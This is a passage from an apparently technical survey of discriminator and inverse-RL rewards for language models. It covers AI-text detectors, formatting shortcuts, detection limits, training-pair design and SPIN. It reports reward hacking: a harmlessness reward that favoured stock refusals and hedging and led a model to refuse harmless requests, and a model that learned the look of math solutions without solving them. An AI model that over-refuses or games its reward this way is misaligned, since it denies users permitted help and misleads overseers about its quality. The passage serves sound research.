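Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on the general-purpose COLING collection, which draws on sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. In one of these detectors, the strongest signs of a human author included line breaks in scientific text and "URL_0", a placeholder for a web link. The strongest sign of a machine author was stock phrases beginning "As an AI language model".

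Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) also found that line breaks mattered when they examined individual decisions on the same collection in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and explained the outputs with SHAP, which takes the difference between a classifier's output for one text and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. The variety of parts of speech was the most important feature for a classifier trained on essays, news and fiction. For one trained on COLING, the number of paragraphs was most important, followed by how well the text compresses.

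The machine texts that the COLING classifier correctly flagged had a median of one paragraph, and the human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17. The classifier often mistook single-paragraph human texts for machine text. It wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the sample, and these also had a median of one paragraph.

Pudasaini and colleagues call paragraph count a formatting artifact. They counted paragraphs by splitting texts at line breaks, so some of the "paragraphs" may be wrapped lines, the same pipeline artifact that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found in the collection's arXiv abstracts. The human texts correctly classified as human had a median length of 212 words, which would take up about 17 lines at 76 characters per line.

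### Why a learner prefers easy cues

Part of the reason is visible in how a logistic regression learns. With human texts labelled 1, machine texts 0 and D defined as before, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average of

(label − D) × (value of the feature).

At the start of training, D is 1/2 for every text. If a feature is either present or absent, the average pull on its weight is then a quarter of the difference between its frequencies in the two sources. In the earlier example, 98% of human answers and 2% of the model's have a formatting habit, while 80% of human answers and 60% of the model's are helpful. The pull is 0.24 on the weight for the habit and 0.05 on the weight for helpfulness, so the classifier learns the habit first.

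Learning the habit then slows down the learning of helpfulness. A classifier that has fitted only the habit gives D = 0.98 to answers with it and D = 0.02 to answers without it. Its errors are tiny for nearly all answers, so the gradient on the helpfulness weight drops from 0.05 to about 0.004. With unlimited training, this classifier would still reach the ideal weights, but in practice training stops long before that. A cue that separates the two sources perfectly leaves almost no error from which to learn other features.

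Another reason neural networks favour easy cues is that they must first learn to detect the harder ones. A double space appears directly in the input, whereas judging whether an argument is sound requires combining information from the whole text. The network has to build an internal feature for soundness before it can give that feature any weight, and the training signal for building it comes from the same shrinking error.

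Voznyuk and Grabovoy's training experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned a network called RoBERTa on the arXiv collections, where it scored 0.995 to 0.997. On four other collections that lacked the line-break cue, it scored 0.333, the result of giving every text the same label. When they removed the formatting differences before training, the average score on those four collections rose to 0.652. The words of the training texts were the same both times, so more general cues had been available in the first run, but either the network did not learn them or the line breaks overrode them.

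A second network, DeBERTa, could not use these formatting differences because its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, discards line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv collections, about as well as the 27-feature classifier did without formatting differences. What a discriminator can learn about formatting therefore depends on its tokenizer, which a developer might choose for quite different reasons. Language models that write code need a tokenizer that preserves line breaks, so a discriminator built from such a model could use them.

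Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried leaving the texts unchanged and giving less weight to training examples that could be classified by surface features. This failed on the SemEval arXiv collection. Surface features were enough to classify almost every example with about 99% confidence, so almost every example lost its weight, and the network again gave every text the same label. When a cue is this reliable, there are too few counterexamples to learn from, so the cue has to be removed from the text.

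Adversarial training can also produce counterexamples, such as when the policy learns to wrap its lines. The classifier then makes more errors, which it can reduce by learning harder cues. A discriminator trained alongside the policy would therefore learn the differences roughly from easiest to hardest, but this doesn't guarantee that it would learn anything like quality before training ends.

### What a shared pipeline would remove

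The human and model text in a discriminator's training data often come from different sources, as in the arXiv collections. Demonstrations may be taken from a website, a database or a set of documents, while the policy's responses come directly from the model. A careful developer would convert both in the same way, including their line breaks, quotation marks, links and markup.

That should eliminate wrapped lines, double spaces and link placeholders, along with most of the paragraph-count cue if the paragraphs really are wrapped lines. Giving both sides the same prompts would weaken cues that reflect what a text is about more than who wrote it, because two answers to the same question are less likely to differ in topic. The leading features in one of Dugan and colleagues' detectors for general text included two such cues, HTML code and software licence notices.

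Human and model text would still differ in wording after passing through a shared pipeline. With the formatting differences gone, the 27-feature classifier still scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the arXiv abstracts, and the classifier that counts words scored 0.88 to 0.92. The peer reviews are closer to the shared-pipeline case, because Dugan and colleagues put human and machine reviews into one template with identical bold section headings to push their detectors towards more substantive features. Even so, every detector they trained and tested on the same model's reviews reached an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, including one that used only grammar, punctuation, emojis and common function words.

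The double colons also survived the template, because it supplied section headings but left the text under them unchanged. Dugan and colleagues see a good argument for letting a detector use a formatting quirk that models show consistently across contexts. If a reward relied on the same quirk, the policy would learn to drop its double colons without changing its judgement of the paper.

Differences in length can also remain after a shared conversion, because the conversion does not make short answers longer. In two of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's collections, length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.78.

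Detectors are only a partial analogy for a discriminator, because they usually train on text from many models and a discriminator trains on text from only one policy. Some well-known signs of machine text come from post-trained assistants, and Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detectors were weak on text from base models. A policy that starts as a base model may never write "As an AI language model", so its discriminator would have to use other cues. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations would also give the policy some of the demonstrators' habits before the discriminator was trained on any of its text. The detector studies are therefore better evidence about the kinds of cue a discriminator will find than about the particular words.

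Before any reinforcement learning, a developer could run the 27-feature classifier on the demonstrations and the policy's responses. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's reliance on formatting, although ten data points allow only a rough conclusion. The developer could then use the format counterfactual to test whether the reward changes when only the formatting does.

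Word choice is harder to test. A program can confirm that re-wrapping a text left its words alone, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that no edit can change a feature like average word length without changing the words. Replacing "utilize" with "use" preserves the meaning of most sentences, but replacing "significant" with "large" in a statistics paper changes the claim. If the reward changes after a swap like that, the developer still has to work out whether the change in style or in meaning caused this.

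## How detection weakens as model text approaches human text

A shared pipeline removes some of the differences between human and model text, and a policy trained against a discriminator learns to remove others. As the two sources become more alike, even the best possible classifier gets worse at telling them apart, and a reward based on that distinction provides less signal.

### A ceiling on detection

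Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event, such as "the text contains a semicolon" or some complicated combination of features. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The AUROC of any detector is at most

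1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the fact that flagging a text is an event, so the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. A detector that flags a fraction x of human texts therefore catches at most a fraction min(x + TV, 1) of machine texts. AUROC is the average catch rate as x runs from 0 to 1, and averaging this maximum gives the formula.

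When the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875. At a TV of 0.1 the limit is 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Detection reliable enough to accuse individual writers requires a much higher TV. For example, a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags only 1% of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

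The best detector often scores below this ceiling. In the earlier example with quotation marks and helpfulness, TV starts at 0.96, all of it due to the quotation marks. Once the policy uses quotation marks as people do, the only remaining difference is that people help 80% of the time and the policy 60%, so TV is 0.2. The ceiling is then 0.68, but the best possible detector, which can only check whether an answer helps, has an AUROC of 0.60. When the policy helps 78% of the time, that detector's AUROC falls to 0.51.

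The theorem does not establish that better models write more like people, but Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that they do. In the first experiment, small networks learned to imitate artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text the models imitate. Real text has too many possible sequences to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Larger models again had a lower TV, but the sorting discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the true distances could be much larger. GPT-2 is also a base model, and post-training may well move a model's text away from human writing.

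### When more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and human and model text differ at all, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. They estimate that the number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples the number.

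Suppose 80% of people's answers are helpful and 70% of the policy's are. Using helpfulness to tell them apart from one answer gives an AUROC of 0.55. With 100 answers from the same unknown author, the number of helpful ones averages 80 for people and 70 for the policy, with a standard deviation of only 4 or 5, and the AUROC rises to about 0.95. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar increase on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier based on word counts went from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of a single text.

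A discriminator reward scores one response at a time, so the single-text limit applies to it. Scoring 100 answers as a batch could reveal that the policy wrote them, but it would not identify which answers made the policy detectable. Chakraborty and colleagues found that detection improves with longer texts, which partly eases the limit, although the sentences of one text depend on each other, so each adds less evidence than a new sample would. The reward should therefore weaken sooner for one-line replies than for essays.

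However, reinforcement learning averages over many thousands of responses, so a slight but consistent difference in reward can still change the policy. The number of responses needed follows the same square law, so a difference half as large takes about four times as many responses to distinguish from noise. As model text approaches human text, the reward becomes weak and takes many more responses to learn from well before it disappears.

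### Base models look human to detectors

How closely real models' text resembles human text depends heavily on post-training. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages, including news stories, Wikipedia articles and paper abstracts. They had base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B continue each sentence, then ran only the continuations through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram.

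When Llama models continued human-written opening sentences, the base model's text averaged a 96.7% probability of human authorship on GPTZero and 98.8% on Pangram. The post-trained model's text averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen and for AI-generated openings.

As a check, Xu and colleagues trained the post-trained models further on educational web pages, using plain next-token prediction. This restored much of the lost human score, even though the training used no detector. They conclude that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of post-training and to the surrounding context, rather than to a property that all machine text shares. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which doesn't use detectors, is consistent with this. It compares texts on several dimensions of linguistic variation, and a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest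 to the human texts overall.

Passing a commercial detector is easier than being indistinguishable from people. Such detectors may be trained on little base-model text, whereas a discriminator trains on the policy's own responses. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the discriminator's situation in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained new classifiers to tell these replies from human ones. Base models were the hardest to detect, but accuracy was still at least 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Better prompting and selection among candidate replies lowered it only to around 70% to 80%.

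These accuracies set a lower bound on TV, because no classifier can be right more often than 1/2 + TV/2 when there are equal numbers of human and machine texts. An accuracy of 85% implies a TV of at least 0.7, and 70% to 80% implies at least 0.4 to 0.6. A discriminator trained against one of these base models would therefore start with a large difference to learn. Some of that difference would be trivial, such as length. The models had instructions to write a single sentence and the people did not, and word count was among the most useful features on Bluesky and Reddit.

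### Helpful text that looks more like a machine's

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared human, base-model and post-trained continuations of the same human-written openings from news, essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only machine continuations within 20% of the human one's length and removed garbled base-model text. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations as machine-written and 9.2% of the base-model ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% of the post-trained continuations and 2.9% of the base-model ones.

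The two kinds of model had received different prompts, since base models continue raw text and post-trained models expect an instruction. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw text, the post-trained model's detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than the base model's. Base models were also closer to people on a measure that involves no detector. For each position in a text, the team found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of text from before 2023. In news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words for people, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for post-trained models, and the order was the same in all five kinds of writing.

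Yet the post-trained text was much better than the base text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, rated it more fluent in 94% of pairwise comparisons and more relevant to the task in 97%. The judge is also a post-trained assistant and might favour its own style, but a small human evaluation also ranked the post-trained text higher.

So text from a model that nobody trained to be helpful can pass as human, and the more helpful of two assistants can write text that looks more machine-generated. If a developer rewarded one of these post-trained models with Pangram's probability of human authorship, the model could raise its reward by going back to writing like its base version, but its responses would be much less relevant. The earlier example had the same problem, since a policy that helped more often than people do lost reward for helping.

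A discriminator trained on expert answers to users' requests might do better than Pangram here, because a base model often fails to answer the request at all, which would distinguish its text from the experts'. Anand and colleagues did not have the judge score the human continuations, so their results don't show whether the post-trained text was better than the human text.

They then looked for the machine-like style inside the models. At each layer, they averaged the post-trained model's activations over the text it generated, did the same for its base version, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. While the post-trained model wrote, they removed the component of its activations along that direction, using the layer where this lowered Pangram's detection rate the most on 25 trial prompts.

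On new prompts, the removal cut Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of 11 models. For three others the drop was under 10 points, so the style does not always lie along a single direction. Removing random directions, tested on four models, lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. On scales from 1 to 5, the judge scored the altered text 0.76 lower for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance than the ordinary post-trained text. Base text scored 1.69 lower for fluency and 2.82 lower for relevance.

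Much of what detectors pick up can therefore be removed while the text keeps most of its relevance, which suggests that a good part of it is style. But the removal made the text somewhat worse as well as far more human-looking, so a reward based on Pangram's score would have failed the outcome test. The average drop in quality may also understate the loss when the removal works, because two of the five models in the quality comparison were among those whose detection rate had barely changed.

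Pagan and colleagues found a related conflict when generating social media replies. They generated 20 candidates for each post and used a classifier to select the most human-looking one, which is a weak form of optimisation against a discriminator. The selected replies were further in meaning from the real user's reply. Similarity to one person's reply is a narrow standard, since a different reply can be just as good. Still, if the classifier had captured what these users were trying to say, selection should have brought the replies closer to theirs.

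Some of the hardest models to detect, including the base version of Llama 3.1, also differed from people on the largest numbers of topical and emotional word categories. A toxicity score was one of the most consistent signs of authorship. If people wrote the more toxic text, which seems likely on these platforms, a discriminator reward would teach the policy to be toxic. The difference in toxicity is more than an artifact, since readers care about it, but many of the writers might not endorse rewarding toxicity if they reflected on it.

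### New topics and new generators

During training, a discriminator may have to score responses on topics its examples did not cover, from a policy that has changed since the discriminator was last updated. Detectors often fail in similar conditions. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the RoBERTa network on nine of the ten kinds of text in MAGE, a benchmark with 27 text generators, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detectors caught 58.8% of machine texts on average, compared with 80.1% when training had covered every kind.

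The detectors were also badly overconfident. They assigned at least a 0.95 probability of machine authorship to 60.4% of 5,000 human texts from the unfamiliar kinds. A reward of the form log D based on these scores would severely penalize good human writing for being on a new topic.

This danger is smaller for the many reinforcement learning methods that compare a response only with others to the same prompt, because an error that lowers all the scores on a topic by the same amount cancels out. The ranking of human and machine texts within each kind of text was more reliable, with an average AUROC of 0.934. But ranking can fail too. A detector trained on peer reviews had an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 on other peer reviews but only 0.533 on MAGE. The detector trained on all of MAGE's varied text did much better in the other direction, reaching 0.931 on the peer reviews. Broad training data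 helps, although pooling several benchmarks did not eliminate the gap.

In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) report a starker case. Their detector, which learns a numerical representation of style, was 96.0% accurate on RAID, its training benchmark, and 97.8% accurate on the CHEAT abstracts. On a third benchmark, M4, its accuracy was 50.8%, and it caught only 4% of the machine texts. The team explains that RAID contains arXiv abstracts much like CHEAT's, while M4 includes informal writing from places like Reddit. The detector's high scores on RAID and CHEAT therefore mostly reflected familiarity with certain kinds of writing rather than a general grasp of machine style. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier also lost accuracy, falling from 95.3% on RAID to 76.8% on CHEAT and 66.4% on M4.

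In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tried to find out which cues fail on text unlike the training data. They generated texts with seven models, six prompt styles and four kinds of source material: abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. They removed stock phrases, bullet points and other giveaways, then trained a separate detector for each combination, using two networks. Detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data. Accuracy on other source material fell as low as 57%, for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

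For each of 80 linguistic features, such as the share of past-tense verbs or passive constructions, the team measured the gap between human and machine text in the training data and again in the test data. They then checked whether detectors did worse when that gap had changed. The answers depended on the setting:

- When the generating model changed, the strongest correlate for one network was the use of past tenses (correlation 0.42). For the other it was the pronoun "it" (0.39).
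- When only the prompt changed, no feature's overall correlation exceeded 0.12. For reviews written by one Llama model, though, a correlation above 0.7 appeared for the number of short sentences.
- When the source material changed, no feature remained significant after correction for testing 80 of them.

Correlations can't show which features the detectors used, and some of the setting-specific results may be luck. Each rests on only 36 pairs of training and test prompts, and the largest of 80 correlations could easily reach 0.4 by chance. The analysis does undermine the idea that any classifier would find the same stable set of human traits, because the two networks were trained on the same texts and their failures correlated with different features.

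Detectors transferred worst to and from the prompt style that gave the model three human-written texts to imitate, with accuracies of 80% to 89%. Of the six styles, this one is the closest to a policy that has learned from demonstrations.

### What a nearly converged reward can still learn

Imitation leaves many small differences, and their size in the data has little to do with how much they matter. Suppose a policy matches people closely except in two ways. People begin 30% of their answers with a short sentence, and the policy begins 25% that way. People give dangerous advice in one answer in 1,000, and the policy does so in three. An ideal discriminator would weight these differences fairly well, since dangerous advice lowers the log-odds of human authorship by 1.10 and a short opening raises them by only 0.25.

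A real discriminator initially gives more weight to the short opening than to the dangerous advice. As in the logistic regression described earlier, the initial pull on a feature's weight is a quarter of the difference between its frequencies. That is 0.0125 for the short opening and 0.0005 for the dangerous advice, a ratio of 25 to 1. In a sample of 1,000 answers from each source, the difference in short openings would probably be detectable. The dangerous advice would appear about once in the human answers and three times in the policy's, which is too little to learn from. Rescaling the reward to keep the training signal from fading would also enlarge the reward for short openings by the same factor.

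Some differences between model and human text may never disappear. As Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, developers commonly have models choose only among the most likely next words, to avoid the occasional bad choice. A policy sampled that way would lack the unlikely words that people sometimes use, even if its underlying probabilities matched theirs exactly. The discriminator could keep rewarding unusual words long after its reward had stopped helping to improve the content of the answers.

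## Who wrote the two sides of each training pair

The developer chooses which texts the discriminator compares. The demonstrations can come from people or from a stronger model, and the text they are compared with can come from the policy at any stage of its training.

Sun and van der Schaar warn that a poor choice of who writes each side can ruin the reward. An outside author's text differs from the policy's in many ways that have little to do with quality, such as verb choice or format. A classifier trained only to tell the two apart may learn these differences instead of how well a response serves the person who asked. They call this mismatch heterogeneity and expect it to cause reward hacking.

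### Three possible comparisons

They tried three ways of training a discriminator, each time training it once and then leaving it fixed:

- **Demonstrations against the initial model.** The negatives are responses that the model wrote before any training on the demonstrations.
- **Demonstrations against the fine-tuned model.** The negatives come from the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations.
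- **Fine-tuned model against the initial model.** The fine-tuned model's responses replace the demonstrations as the positive examples, so the discriminator never sees the demonstrations.

Sun and van der Schaar expected the cleanest reward from comparing the fine-tuned model's text with the initial model's, because versions of one model wrote both sides. They expected the worst reward from comparing demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's text. Fine-tuning has already made that model's text more like the demonstrations in the qualities that matter, so more of the remaining difference reflects who wrote each side.

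This reasoning assumes that fine-tuning mainly improves the model's quality and leaves the differences in authorship alone. Density ratios show what happens if it doesn't. Write h for the demonstrators' distribution, π₀ for the initial model and π_SFT for the fine-tuned one. With ideal discriminators, the log-odds rewards add up:

log(h/π₀) = log(π_SFT/π₀) + log(h/π_SFT).

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the initial one therefore drops the last term, which covers whatever fine-tuning failed to learn. The comparison keeps everything fine-tuning learned, including style.

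In the earlier example, people help in 80% of answers and have a formatting habit in 98%, while the initial model helps in 60% and has the habit in 2%. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's rates to 75% for helping and 90% for the habit. The log-odds rewards are then:

| Comparison | Reward for the habit | Reward for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations against initial model | 7.78 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuned against initial model | 6.09 | 0.69 |
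| Demonstrations against fine-tuned model | 1.69 | 0.29 |

Here the supposedly cleanest reward still gives the habit of using straight quotation marks about nine times as much weight as helping. The method filters out only artifacts that the model can't copy, and a model can easily copy this habit.

### The experiment

Sun and van der Schaar tested the three rewards on the Harmless and Helpful parts of a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-2 for the Harmless task and Gemma 2B, a larger model from Google, for the Helpful task. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing the dialogues.

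To test a reward, they had the fine-tuned model write N responses to each prompt and used the reward to pick the best one. A public reward model with no role in the training then compared the pick with a response generated without random sampling. Since one model wrote all the candidates, this is a version of the same-author test. These are the picks' win rates on the Harmless task:

| Reward used to pick | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
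|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned against initial model | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations against initial model | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations against fine-tuned model | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Trained on human preference pairs | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

They predicted this order. They also computed log(π_SFT/π₀) from the two models' probabilities, without a discriminator, and the responses chosen this way won 83.5% of the time at N = 50. This supports the view that the successful reward measures how much fine-tuning raised a response's probability.

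In a separate test, GPT-4 compared the responses picked by this reward, which was trained without preference labels, with those picked by the preference-trained one. It compared each pair in both orders, and a response had to win both times. On the Harmless task, the picks of the reward without preference labels won 42.2% of comparisons and lost 22.7%. On the Helpful task, they won 31.8% and lost 38.3%, and they beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses in 93.2% of comparisons.

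A reward that needed no preference labels thus did about as well as one that used them. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, so it may have favoured those that resembled its own. The preference-trained reward was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on other models' responses and then used to rank those of GPT-2 and Gemma.

The two rewards trained on demonstrations picked worse responses the more candidates they had. These failures are harder to interpret, because a reward that responded only to features unrelated to harmlessness would pick more or less at random, and its win rate would stay about the same as N grew.

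One possible reason is that GPT-4's demonstrations were no better by this judge's standard. The public reward model gave them an average score of 1.704, compared with 1.785 for the fine-tuned GPT-2's responses, though GPT-4's content filter blocked some test queries, which may have lowered its average. If the fine-tuned model really was less harmful than GPT-4, an ideal discriminator would slightly penalize harmlessness, just as it penalized helpfulness when a model helped more often than people did. This can't fully explain the failure, because the gap is small and the responses picked by the failed rewards scored only about 1.3 at N = 50. We therefore can't tell from the win rates how much of the failure came from authorship artifacts.

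The models were also small, with at most two billion parameters. A larger model could copy more of GPT-4's style during fine-tuning, and all of that style would enter the reward that worked best here.

### Fine-tuning copies style

Studies of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's text, show that fine-tuning transfers style. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's output. Overlap in exact word sequences was an unreliable clue, but students copied their teachers' preferred part-of-speech templates, which are grammatical patterns such as an adjective followed by a noun. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes similar copying in students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the format markers that these students had copied from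 the training text did not remove the teachers' syntactic patterns.

Two versions of one model can also be easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text:

| Two sources | Classifier accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Chat models from different companies | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| Base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B | 96.8% |
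| Different sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 | 63.1% to 85.5% |
| One model with different sampling methods | 50.0% to 59.6% |

Part of the 96.8% may come from differences in the prompts, because elsewhere in the study base models continued web text while post-trained models answered chat requests. Still, a shared origin doesn't guarantee similar text.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used much lighter training and could still distinguish the adapted models' text from the originals'. They adapted two models to mathematics with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Sun and van der Schaar also fine-tuned with LoRA. They rate the heterogeneity between their initial and fine-tuned models as "low", but even low heterogeneity gives a discriminator stylistic cues to learn.

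### Pairs from one author

Preference data avoids the problem when the same model writes both responses in a pair, because authorship then can't determine the label. The label instead depends on which response a person judges better or a reward model scores higher.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared several ways of building such pairs. They trained Llama 2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Their prompts were the same throughout, but the authors of the responses and the source of the labels varied. Two chat benchmarks then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

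| Responses in each pair | What decides the preferred one | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Both from Llama 2 | Reward model | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Both from Gemma 2 | Reward model | 13.1% | 11.6% |
| One from Gemma 2, one from Mistral | Reward model | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| One from Gemma 2, one from Mistral | Authorship: always Gemma 2 | 9.0% | 6.7% |

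The last two rows use the same responses. The reward model scored Gemma 2's response higher in roughly 70% of pairs, so labelling by author instead of by score reversed about three labels in ten. That was enough to make the trained model worse than the untrained one on both measures, although a length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 12.6% to 13.3%.

The advantage of same-author pairs is less clear. Huang and Goyal built each one from the best and worst of five responses, but each mixed pair from only one response per model. When they instead chose each mixed pair from five responses per model to maximise the difference in reward, the scores rose to 13.2% and 12.0%, about the same as for pairs from Gemma 2 alone. Mixing authors did little harm if the labels depended on quality. Pairs from Llama 2 itself still gave the best results, perhaps because the model could learn from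 them which of its own tendencies to change.

Authorship labels may also do damage because they often put the worse response on the preferred side. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on the rejected ones. But quality alone doesn't explain what the model learned from these labels. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks for bold text and bullet points. These were more common in Gemma 2's responses than in Mistral's.

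Huang and Goyal saw a similar failure when people wrote the preferred side. They used DPO to train Llama 2 to prefer human solutions to school mathematics problems over its own. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the trained model also wrote more digits, often in repetitive sentences with nonsensical calculations. It had learned something about how worked solutions look without getting better at solving the problems. This is indirect evidence about discriminator rewards because DPO doesn't train a separate discriminator, but the labels identified which text was human and which was the model's, as a discriminator's labels do.

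### An earlier and a later version of one model

Beigi and colleagues recovered a known reward using contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which compares one response from a model after reinforcement learning with four from its fine-tuned predecessor. This comparison is much like the one that worked best for Sun and van der Schaar.

The training between their two versions had maximised that known reward. Sun and van der Schaar's training made GPT-4's text more probable, so by the same logic their reward measures resemblance to GPT-4 in whatever respects the smaller model learned.

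The recovered reward still contained artifacts despite the shared lineage. When the original reward was for harmlessness, Beigi and colleagues found 19 features that they link to reward hacking. Seven were stock refusals, seven were deferential or hedging phrases, and five were phrases that invoked safety. An assistant could use all of these while refusing a reasonable request.

Beigi and colleagues found these features by using a sparse autoencoder to split the reward into parts and checking which parts were unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. Penalising them in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have an idea of what bad behaviour looks like. The two models' responses alone show that the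 later model refuses more often, but not which refusals are mistakes.

### When the "human" side is another model

Even a discriminator that learned no authorship artifacts could at best recover the aims behind the demonstrations, and language models often wrote those demonstrations. GPT-4 wrote all of the demonstrations for Sun and van der Schaar, GPT-5.1 wrote those for Wiliński and colleagues, and GPT-5 Chat was the teacher model for Ma and colleagues. Cost is one reason. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), getting users to write ideal responses on a large scale would be prohibitively expensive and mentally demanding.

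Sun and van der Schaar chose GPT-4 because of its reputation as one of the best-aligned models. Its responses reflect human judgement indirectly, through the text it learned from, the ratings used in its post-training and its developer's decisions about what it should refuse. Errors can enter at each stage. If GPT-4 learned to hedge because raters rewarded hedging, its demonstrations will contain hedges, and a reward that reproduces what GPT-4 was trained to do will favour them even if the raters would have preferred a straight answer.

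The demonstrator's refusals also affect what the data covers. The Harmless task had about 42,500 training prompts, but GPT-4's content filter left only 25,600 demonstrations. The other 40% or so of the prompts had no example of a good response, and they probably include many of the most dangerous requests. A person who values harmlessness might answer such a request by explaining the danger or suggesting where to get help. The data has no such answers for the blocked prompts, so the reward's scores there depend on how well it generalises from milder ones.

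Model-written demonstrations are useful for giving a small model some of a larger one's abilities. They also allow controlled experiments like Beigi and colleagues'.

Sun and van der Schaar's results can't support a claim about human values, because they include no evidence from people. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, and the judges were GPT-4 and two public reward models.

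## Self-play fine-tuning and its implicit reward

In Sun and van der Schaar's experiment, the score that picked the most harmless responses was a log ratio of two models' probabilities, computed without a discriminator. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, SPIN, around the same kind of ratio. SPIN trains a model to prefer a dataset's responses to its own.

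### One round of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each round has four steps:

1. The current model, "old", writes a response to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Each of these responses forms a pair with the dataset's response to the same prompt. The dataset's response is always the winner.
3. A copy of the model, "new", trains on the pairs. The reward for a response is λ log(new/old), where new and old are the probabilities that the two models give it and λ is a scaling constant. The loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's.
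4. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The loss falls from 0.69 when the gap is zero to 0.05 when the gap is 3, so training widens the gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a loss of the same form, but its labels record which response a judge preferred, while SPIN's record only where each response came from.

The reward takes this form because of the KL penalty. If a policy maximises a discriminator's score minus λ times its KL divergence from the old model, the formula derived earlier for a fixed reference model gives the score as λ log(new/old) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within a pair. Chen and colleagues therefore require the discriminator to have this form, so training it to recognise the dataset's responses also produces the improved policy, with no reinforcement learning stage.

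### Where training stops

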